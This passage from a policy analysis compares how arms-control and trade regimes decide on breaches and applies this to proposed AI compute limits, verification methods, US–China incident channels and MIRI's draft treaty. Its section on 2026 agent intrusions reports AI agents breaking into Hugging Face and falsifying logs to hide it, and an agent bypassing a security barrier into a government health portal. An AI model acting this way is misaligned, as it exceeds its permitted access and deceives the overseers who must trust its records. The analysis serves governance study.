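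A government could also escape the penalty, which was a deduction from its future allowance, by refusing to accept a limit for the next period. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but took on no second limit. The protocol required an amendment before any penalty could be legally binding, but the parties created the committee and its penalties by an ordinary decision and never adopted an amendment.

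### Commissions that could only discuss

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Its inspections were unusually close. For thirteen years, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But the treaty's Special Verification Commission, where the two governments discussed compliance, could act only if both agreed. It resembled the invented commission of A and B, but had no rule for a tied vote.

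In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States relied on intelligence that it mostly kept secret. Russia asked what missile the Americans meant, and acknowledged the 9M729 only after Washington named it in 2017. American officials said that Russia had tested the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and over shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed such fixed-launcher tests for some other types of missile. Russia said the 9M729's range was 480 km. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and the missile's container, but the United States replied that nobody could establish a missile's range by looking at it.

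Russia made its own accusations, mainly that American missile defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles. The commission met in 2016 and 2017 without resolving either side's complaints.

On 4 December 2018 Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. NATO's other members supported the finding. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its obligations the same day. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States flew a test cruise missile more than 500 km from a launcher of the type Russia had complained about. American officials maintained that the launchers in Romania, as configured, could not launch such a missile.

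The allies' support strengthened the American case politically, but it didn't bind Russia. A commission with a neutral chair could perhaps have asked for the flight data or an inspection of the Romanian launchers. It might have found violations on both sides, or on neither.

New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had a similar body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which decided by consensus. Wasil and colleagues note that it did not meet after October 2021. Russia stopped allowing inspections in August 2022. In January 2023 the United States declared Russia in non-compliance for blocking inspections and refusing to convene the commission. The next month President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine.

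The United States called the suspension legally invalid. In June it revoked Russian inspectors' visas and withheld some of the data it owed, calling these steps countermeasures. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's weapons limits, but neither could check the other as the treaty provided. The treaty expired in February 2026. Because the treaty had only two parties and its commission worked by consensus, either government could disable the commission by not attending.

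### The wider pattern

Two-party treaties rarely bring in outsiders even to gather evidence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. Under bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases, and international organizations supplied the inspectors in 4.9%. Under multilateral treaties, international organizations supplied them in 47.4% of cases.

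They explain this mainly by the number of parties. Two governments can arrange mutual inspections, but a hundred would struggle to. An organization's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. By contrast, all ten clauses that protect satellites and other national surveillance from interference are in bilateral treaties, as are all seven bans on concealment.

These figures cover who inspects, not who decides whether a treaty has been broken. An international inspectorate can report to a body that decides by majority, as in the IAEA, or to one that a single government can block. Still, the figures suggest that a treaty between two rivals would depart from past practice if it let an outsider either inspect or decide on a breach.

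| | IAEA | Chemical Weapons Convention | WTO | Kyoto Protocol | INF and New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports the facts | Inspectors, through the Director General | Inspectors and, since 2018, the identification team | The panel | Expert review teams | Each side's inspectors and intelligence services |
| Determiner | Board of Governors | Executive Council or the full membership | The panel, once members adopt its report | Enforcement branch | Each side for itself |
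| Vote | Majority of those voting | Two-thirds, of all members in the Executive Council and of those voting in the full membership | Adopted unless all object | Three-quarters, with majorities in both groups of countries | Both sides must agree |
| Standard | Non-compliance undefined; inability to verify is enough for a report | "Reasonable grounds" to identify a user of chemical weapons; none fixed for non-compliance | Objective assessment of facts and law | Emissions measured against a limit | None fixed |
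| Consequence | Report to the Security Council; loss of assistance or membership rights | Loss of rights; referral to the Security Council | Retaliation limited to the damage | 1.3 tonnes deducted for each excess tonne; no selling of allowances | Chosen by each side |
| If the body cannot agree | No finding | A challenge inspection goes ahead, but there is no finding | The ruling becomes binding unless a party appeals | No penalty | No joint finding |
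| How governments avoided the result | Relied on allies with a veto in the Security Council | Relied on others not to request an inspection | Appealed to an empty Appellate Body | Withdrew or refused a new limit | Withheld agreement or stayed away |

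## What would count as a breach of an AI training or deployment commitment?

Kyoto's enforcement branch only had to compare a country's emissions with a numerical limit, whereas the IAEA's Board had to decide what "non-compliance" meant. An AI agreement would probably require both kinds of decision. No treaty yet limits the size of AI training runs, so the commitments discussed here come from proposals and domestic regulation.

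### What states might promise

Baker and colleagues list rules that governments might write for the largest AI models. Developers might have to test a model for dangerous abilities, disclose how much computation they used, or stop work on a model whose risks they cannot manage. Other rules would restrict military models or require a country to share access to its best models. The table lists five commitments that a party could be accused of breaching.

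| Commitment | Evidence it yields | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold: no training run above a set amount of computation, or none without notice | Chip counts, running times, power use, operators' logs | Whether the estimate is accurate enough, and which computation belongs to one run |
| Declared chip clusters: the state reports where its AI chips are and lets inspectors count them | Declarations, inspections, production and sales records, satellite images | Whether missing chips point to an error or to concealment |
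| Monitored training runs: a verifier checks the work on declared chips | Logs, repeated samples of the work, readings from devices attached to the chips | Whether unexplained computation matters |
| Evaluations before release | Test results, and proof that the tested model is the released one | Whether the results show an unacceptable danger |
| Limits on deployed agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision | Usage records, incident reports, complaints from outsiders | Who answers for what the agent did, and how serious it was |

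The same compute threshold can define different breaches, depending on the rule attached to it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and gives its developer extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Crossing the threshold is lawful, but neglecting those duties is a breach. If an international agreement capped training at that level, crossing the threshold would itself be a breach. A notification rule would let a state cross it after declaring the run. An accuser could easily show that a state had made no declaration, but would still have to prove that the run was large enough to need one.

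Regulators have little experience in proving such a breach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that European, American and British policymakers have all relied on developers' own figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

### How a verifier would check

Baker and colleagues break the task into four claims that a state would have to prove: that its declared AI work is what the state says it is, that the models, data and code in that work meet the rules, that its known data centres have no unexplained capacity, and that it has no hidden data centres. If all four are true, the state cannot have used a large amount of computing power to break the rules.

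According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. The paper also describes "compute accounting", which a data centre could use to show that known chips did not carry out a forbidden run. The operator keeps a register of what the chips did, and the verifier repeats a sample of that work in a separate data centre that both sides trust. If the register proves accurate, the operator has to show that the remaining chip time is too short for a violation.

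A verifier evaluating a model needs to know that it is testing the right one. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and reveals neither side's secrets. Deployed models are harder to monitor because the verifier has to know about every copy. One approach is to secure a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that they cannot leave a data centre, and to monitor that data centre closely.

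Harack and colleagues proposed a similar combination of measures in 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares their proposal with seven others and lists its measures as inspectors, cameras, monitoring devices, challenge inspections, a registry of chip locations, and official approval before training begins. It finds that all eight proposals concentrate on chips already under supervision and give less attention to finding the others. The research group Epoch AI searched public sources for large sites only, and identified facilities that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first part of verification to fail if dangerous models come to need less computation.

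Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness. Power meters and cloud companies' billing records can already reveal large computing jobs in rough terms. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed. They include chips that count their own operations and cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model. Ansari cites an estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely, so a treaty that depended on them would have to wait at least five and a half years after serious work began. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful, because they think physical access to data centres can often substitute for missing technology.

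### What verification gives away

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online publication on military and foreign affairs, argued that every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. It describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and a joint secretariat checks records of chip use. To find out whether a run stayed below the agreed threshold, the secretariat might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the training work. It could also learn from these how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which data centres do national-security work.

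AI tools that detect a forbidden run can also extract secrets from data that looked harmless, so a government has to consider what future tools could extract from the records the verifier keeps. If it releases less data as a result, more uncertainty remains, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. The article compares missile silos, which are easy to see and recognize, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. A large AI cluster is visible from outside like a silo, but its permitted and prohibited uses are mixed together inside.

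The writer proposes "filterability" as a remedy. A monitoring system would separate the compliance result from everything else, and the inspected state could check what the verifier had collected, kept and passed on. The writer admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

Filtering would also affect who decides. If a sealed device reports only whether a run was above or below the limit, its report serves as both the finding of fact and the determination, and the engineers who wrote its counting rule will have decided much of what counts as a breach. An accused government could not show where the device had gone wrong, and its accuser could not produce the kind of public evidence that Iklé thought governments needed before they could act.

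### Applying a numerical limit

The following figures are an illustration. An agreement limits each training run to 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each rated at 990 trillion operations a second, works on one model for 30 days. At full speed the chips would perform:

10,000 chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.57 × 10²⁵ operations

As in the dispute between A and B, the result depends on utilization, the share of that speed the chips actually reach. The total is about 1.03 × 10²⁵ at 40% utilization, which breaks the limit, and about 0.90 × 10²⁵ at 35%, which does not. The state breaks the limit if utilization is above about 39%. If inspectors can estimate utilization only to within five percentage points, they can't tell whether a run within about 13% of the limit broke it.

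Compute accounting might settle a different dispute about the same cluster, in which its owner denies having trained any large model there. The cluster had 7.2 million chip-hours available that month. If the verifier confirmed that 6.5 million of them went to permitted work, the other 700,000 could have supplied only about 10²⁴ operations at 40% utilization, which is a tenth of the limit.

Negotiators could avoid arguing about utilization by writing a fixed figure into the agreement, such as 40% for every cluster, or by limiting chip-hours instead of operations. Either rule would be easier to apply but less accurate. With a 40% figure, a state whose chips ran at 35% could be counted as over the limit even though it had performed fewer operations than the limit allows. The agreement would also have to specify which operations count, because the same chip can perform more of them per second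 when it uses less precise numbers.

A state could also breach an absolute rule without anybody being able to prove it. Baker and colleagues note that verification often relies on random samples and approximations, so a small violation may look the same as statistical noise. Their methods could check a rule covering 90% of a large model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it.

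### How much proof is enough?

In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. According to War on the Rocks, each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was prepared to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

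The same choice arises for AI. Suppose an agreement covers 10,000 sites, of which 50 (0.5%) are in violation. A test that catches 90% of violations and gives a false alarm at 1% of compliant sites will flag 45 sites in violation and about 100 compliant ones, so a flagged site has a 31% chance of being in violation. If a second, independent test of the same quality also flags the site, the chance rises to about 98%.

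A 31% chance of a violation would be a good reason to send inspectors but not to impose sanctions. Carlson proposes "more likely than not" as the standard for finding that a state diverted nuclear material. One alarm would not meet that standard, but two easily would. Even two would not provide the certainty that Lavrov demanded over Syria. Requiring a second alarm also reduces the number of compliant sites wrongly accused from about 100 to one, but raises the number of missed violations from five to nine or ten.

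Governments acting in good faith can draw different conclusions from the same alarm. A government that believes 5% of its rival's sites are in violation, instead of 0.5%, would put the chance that a site is in violation at about 83% after a single alarm. No sensor can resolve that disagreement, because it is about how far to trust the rival before any test takes place.

Real error rates are less certain than those in the illustration. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only where the data centre's operator cooperates. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. If false alarms occurred at 5% of compliant sites instead of 1%, the chance that an alarm indicated a violation would be only about 8%.

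The 98% figure depends on the two tests being independent. Two sensors on one power line can fail for the same reason, and two analysts can rely on the same faulty software. CCTV News, in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), relayed a CNN report that a chatbot used by an American intelligence analyst had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. US forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer looked again at the intelligence report. A second report based on the same chatbot's answer would have seemed to confirm the first without being independent of it.

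### What counts as one training run

In the first section's dispute, B copied a model and continued to train the copy under a new name. Similar questions arise when a developer that isn't trying to hide anything abandons a run halfway, restarts one after a hardware failure, builds this year's model on last year's, or uses a great deal of computation to produce its training data.

Training also has stages. In pre-training, developers train a model on a very large body of data, and in post-training they refine it. The finished model then uses further computation each time it answers a question. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training but expect that agreements may eventually have to cover the later stages too. If a treaty limits "training" without naming the stages, each party can choose the definition that suits it.

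Counting all training that builds on the same model as one run would answer B, but it would also restrict routine maintenance. Once a model had reached the limit, even an hour of further training to correct a fault would be a breach. The parties could exempt small updates, but somebody would then have to decide which updates count as small.

### Whether a model is too dangerous to release

Evaluations raise harder questions than computation does. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test how much a model would help somebody obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the results "are deemed to indicate unmanageable risk", the developer must reduce the risk before releasing the model widely. The example does not specify who decides whether the risk is unmanageable. That omission is fair in a study of verification methods that expressly leaves the choice of organizations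 to others, but copying the phrase into a treaty would recreate the problem of "assessment" in Resolution 1441.

Technical checks can prove that a test was genuine without showing what its result means. Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of evaluation is at an early stage, so even a verifier with secure access to the right model may be unable to confirm some of its important properties. Negotiators could replace judgment about a model's properties with a numerical limit, such as a maximum score on a particular test. Baker and colleagues think a verifier could check such a score, but point out that a separate analysis would have to show whether the score reflects how dangerous the model is.

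The United States and China might also present different kinds of evidence. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes an emerging Chinese system of duties on developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure the American developer Anthropic has advocated. If each government accepted only its own testers' results, a model could pass in one country and fail in the other, so the agreement would need a rule about whose results count.

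### When a company's act is the state's

Private companies train most of the leading models, but states would sign the agreement. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state is responsible for its own organs, for bodies that exercise governmental authority, and for private parties that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is not responsible for a company's conduct merely because the company is based there. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice set a demanding test for control. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Nicaraguan rebels, but the Court would not attribute their violations of the laws of war to the United States without proof that it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred.

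By that standard, a laboratory that secretly exceeded a training limit with its own money would not put its government in breach of a promise that "no party will train" a model above that limit. Treaty drafters have two ways to close this gap. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. Under a similar rule for AI, the secret run would put the state in breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead requires each member to prohibit people on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do. If an AI agreement took this approach, a state that had passed the necessary law and enforced it properly could answer that it had kept its promise, and the dispute would then be about whether its enforcement was good enough.

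Work that crosses borders complicates both models. An American company might train a model with a foreign partner in a third country's data centre. War on the Rocks treats training runs spread across several firms or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from detecting a secret cluster. The agreement could assign such a run to the state where the chips are, the state where the developer is based, or both.

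Deployment commitments are also hard to apply to open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify. According to CNA, Chinese developers increasingly promote such models. Once a developer has published one, neither the developer nor its government can monitor every copy. If a user abroad turned a copy into a harmful agent, China might reasonably deny that it had deployed anything, while the injured state might reply that the decision to publish the model was the breach.

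### The agent intrusions of 2026

Two incidents in 2026 involved AI agents from the American company OpenAI. In July, during a test, nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, they also tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. The other incident began in June, when an agent gathering Australian medical data met a security barrier. CCTV News reported that the agent found a way around the barrier by itself, entered a government health data portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server.

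Suppose the United States had promised, before the two intrusions, that "no party will deploy an AI agent that enters computer systems without permission". Both intrusions lacked permission, but the Hugging Face agents were taking part in a test. If "deploy" means release to customers, the United States kept its promise in the Hugging Face case. If it means any operation outside a sealed environment, the agents' escape from the test might itself have been a deployment. Nobody appears to have ordered either intrusion, so a rule that required intent would probably excuse both. The promise also restricts what a "party" deploys, and it is unclear whether that includes deployments by OpenAI, which is not part of the US government.

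Experts VOA interviewed differed on which incidents would trigger the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. An intrusion like the Australian one would meet that test. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian case, as CCTV News reported it, would probably not qualify. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks. The victim may not be able to tell these apart at first, because the traces on its own servers do not show what the developer intended.

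In both cases the developer held much of the evidence. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which it published in August. In the Australian case, CCTV News reported that OpenAI noticed the intrusion only during a review in August and told the Australian authorities by email on 10 September. The company apologized publicly on 28 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called such incidents unacceptable. A country that learns of an intrusion from the company responsible can do little to establish the facts independently unless it can examine that company's records. Those records may need checking too, since logs were falsified in the Hugging Face attack.

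A duty to report incidents would be easier to apply than a ban on them, but the agreement would need to specify when the reporting period begins. The September email would have been late if notice were due within thirty days of the intrusion, but on time if the thirty days ran from discovery and OpenAI found the intrusion on or after 11 August. Triolo noted that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to them. Without such rules, a government could miss its deadline because the company had not told it about the incident.

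Outsiders' accounts can also reflect a government's interests. China's state broadcaster, CCTV News, called the Australian case the world's first autonomous AI intrusion into a government system. That may be accurate, but if the United States and China had an agreement, the claim would come from one party's broadcaster and concern the other party's leading company.

### Red lines or response levels

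Washington and Beijing have not published a definition of a breach. President Trump said on 20 November, the day after meeting President Xi in Shenzhen, that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

Liu Chong, a Chinese analyst, wants a system that adjusts the level of response as the risk from AI changes, rather than an abstract red line. He directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, by the Korean journalist Choi, draws on the South China Morning Post and reports that Liu thinks AI is changing too quickly for anybody to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. Under his proposal, China and the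 United States would not need the same industrial policy or have to share core technology or model weights, but they would need common terms that governments, companies and researchers all understand. These terms would cover, for example, how much autonomy is dangerous, which model behaviour counts as a security incident, and when growing risk should slow or stop training.

Li Yan, who directs research on technology and cybersecurity at the same institute, is more open to fixed limits. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, Li suggests that a multilateral framework could cap the intensity of competition or draw red lines around it. Li also proposes that the two countries notify each other of major AI incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together. The two positions are compatible, since governments could prohibit a few acts outright and use response levels for everything else.

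Liu has a good case where the technology is changing faster than negotiators can revise a text. A compute threshold set in 2026 might capture the wrong models by 2028, and a red line would first be used when governments were most suspicious of each other. But a system with four response levels has three boundaries, and somebody must still decide when events have crossed each of them. Less depends on any one decision, however. If the second level called for an exchange of technical data and the third added an inspection, two governments that disagreed about which of the two applied could still begin by exchanging the data.

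## Who decides under current AI arrangements and proposals?

No international agreement in force in December 2026 limits how large an AI training run may be. There is no binding "2026 UN AI treaty", although some websites describe one. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and puts no limit on training. The current rules consist of a loose arrangement between Washington and Beijing, voluntary promises by companies, and national and European law. Outside the European Union, the people who decide whether somebody has broken these rules are mostly the people who have to follow them.

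### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI near San Francisco in 2023. The follow-up in Switzerland a year later went badly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical problem and turned the conversation to American export controls. The two governments still agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not provide for inspections or say who would decide whether one of them had broken the promise.

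In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council as referring to "AI incidents". Neither announcement defined an incident. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House also had not specified a starting date or what information each side would share. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

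Suppose the channel is working and an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. The company has to notice and tell the US government, which has to judge whether the incident is serious enough to report to China. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents and bills to require it have stalled in Congress. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides that power among several ministries and has no central body that specializes in AI safety.

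Paul Triolo, the technology consultant VOA interviewed, expects the two governments to agree on a threshold for notices and to assign technical staff to the work, perhaps in their existing safety institutes. Even with a threshold, each government would judge its own incidents. To show that it should have received a notice, the other government would need to find traces of the incident in its own systems.

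War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and have no enforcement or verification. This is sensible for a hotline, because governments would call less often if a call counted as an admission of breach and led to penalties. But it also means the channel could do little to prove a violation of a later agreement, because the evidence would come from the government under suspicion.

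The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi calls on both countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Bessent's version would be very hard to enforce. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's recommendation is arguably "involved", and the other government could not observe the officer or the computer.

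Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. The department did not have to prove a breach first, just as A does not have to when it stops selling chips to B.

### Companies that judge themselves

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported. Lee and Hedlin note that the companies promised to identify and fix safety problems but did not promise to report them to regulators or to meet any deadline. The accord is voluntary and sets no consequences for a company that breaks it. If an auditor finds that a company has broken it, nobody is responsible for acting on that finding.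 The administration's "Super Intelligence Force" is working on ways to report incidents to the government, but it is not a regulator and cannot enforce its recommendations.

The leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards the company will apply if it does. The developer decides whether a model has acquired one of these abilities. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gave that decision to the company's leadership, advised by an internal safety group. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

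A developer knows its models better than any outsider and can decide quickly. But the same company writes the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, interprets the results and stands to lose if it finds that the threshold has been crossed. It can also change the framework afterwards. Governments that wrote a treaty relying on such frameworks would be accepting each company's judgment about itself.

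A California law in force since January 2026 adds a partial outside check. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A court would decide whether the developer had broken its framework, although the developer would still have chosen the thresholds.

Governments can also intervene before a release. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that the United States has created a de facto licensing system, in which officials use export controls to decide which American models can be released to the public, which are limited to approved users, and which are banned. He thinks China is moving towards something similar. On his account, each government can already rule on its own companies' models but has no say over the other's.

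### The European Commission and the compute presumption

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to settling who decides. A company whose model crosses the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The company may argue that the model should not be classified as having "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The Commission decides, and if it rejects the argument, the model keeps its classification.

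The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must use criteria listed in the law, such as the number of users and the quality of the training data. A company can ask for a new assessment six months after a designation. If a company neglects its duties, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

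Under the presumption, the company has to persuade the Commission that its model is safe enough to escape the extra duties, so unclear evidence counts against the company. Blix took roughly the same position on Iraq's missing records, but the EU wrote its rule into law before any dispute arose.

Two rival powers could not easily copy this procedure. The Commission can rule on companies because 27 states gave it that authority and because companies want to sell in those states' market. It does not rule on whether the United States or China has broken a promise.

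### The draft treaty on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization whose leaders believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would kill everybody if developers built it with anything like current methods. The earlier of its two versions, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by two of those leaders. Its writers admit that they are not well versed in international law. The later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Both texts are illustrations for negotiators to revise, but they are worth testing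 because they specify who would do what in much more detail than other AI proposals.

Article XI sets out what happens when one party suspects another of a violation. The accuser notifies the accused, the head of the treaty's technical staff and the Executive Council, a committee of member governments. The accused must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the accuser is not satisfied, it can take the matter to the Council, which can ask the technical staff for more documents, hold closed meetings or order a challenge inspection under Article X. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", a term that includes military strikes.

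Under Article X, inspectors must get access to the suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's order. If the accused used its full five days and the Council took another day to decide, inspectors could arrive on the seventh day. That is far quicker than conciliation under the Vienna Convention, but Article XI sets no deadline for the Council's finding.

The two versions differ most in who sits on the Council and how it votes.

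| | Website draft | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Executive Council | 15: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected for two years | The United States and China, which can admit others |
| Challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Finding of a violation | Majority | Consensus |
| Who assesses compliance | An international agency, using its own inspections and states' intelligence | The technical body, plus separate American and Chinese verification efforts |
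| Review of a Protective Action | Majority, with a report to all parties | Consensus |
| If the Council cannot agree | It votes, and a motion without a majority fails | It takes no decision |

Under the website draft, eight members could order an inspection in China or the United States against that country's wishes, because no member has a veto. A finding of violation might need fewer votes, because the draft does not make clear whether "a majority" means a majority of the whole Council or of the members present. Ten members make a quorum, so if only those present count, six governments could find a nuclear power in breach and recommend military action against it. A final text would have to specify which majority is meant.

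Under the paper's version, the Council could not find the United States or China in breach unless the accused government agreed. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council because it reflects "the underlying geopolitical realities" and can change the rules quickly. They are probably right about what the US and Chinese governments would accept. But Washington and Moscow gave their compliance commissions the same voting rule, and those commissions could not settle the most serious disputes. The paper's Council would work well against a smaller state with no ally on it, but the two countries most able to build superintelligence could each block a finding against itself.

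Both texts model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its default, so that an inspection goes ahead only if the Executive Council approves it. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. Lists agreed in advance are supposed to prevent delay, but a government could still object to every name.

The paper has a much stronger default for declared training. A run between the two thresholds cannot begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. A disagreement between them therefore stops the training, whereas a disagreement in the Executive Council stops enforcement. This gives a state a reason to hide a large training run, because its rival can veto a declared run, but the state can veto a finding against itself if a secret run is discovered.

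The website draft also deals with withdrawal, which Canada used to escape the Kyoto Protocol's penalties. A state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips under supervision. After it leaves, other countries may still take Protective Actions against it.

### What Article XII does to Article XI

Article XI specifies who decides whether the agreement has been violated, but Article XII lets any party act without waiting for that decision. A party may take Protective Actions if there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate, and a party should use them only as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions.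 But it can skip those measures in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and it decides for itself whether a situation qualifies.

The party that acts must publish a statement naming its targets and its conditions for stopping. The Executive Council then reviews the action. If it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can use its Article XI powers against that party.

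Consider how this would work between the United States and China under the paper's version. American intelligence believes that China has 1,000 undeclared Nvidia H100 chips in a warehouse and is using them to train a model. At 40% of their rated speed, the chips would reach the banned size in about a month:

10²⁴ operations ÷ (1,000 chips × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

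The United States sends a notice, and on the fifth day China answers that the chips run a weather model. The United States asks for an inspection, but China votes against it, and the Council cannot override that vote. The procedure has ended in less than a week without a decision from the Council, the body named to decide whether there was a violation. The United States can now decide that its evidence is credible and bomb the warehouse. When the Council reviews the attack, the United States can block a finding against itself.

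The website draft would work better because eight other members could send inspectors to the warehouse. But Article XII does not require the United States to wait for the inspectors' report.

The United States could easily bring this warehouse under Article XII, because the definitions in Article II have the parties assume that any unauthorized development exceeding the training limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. The United States would need evidence only of the model's size, not of China's intent or the model's capabilities. China could dispute that size in all the ways that A and B disputed theirs. The paper sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. The 1,000 chips would pass that limit in three days, before China's explanation was due.

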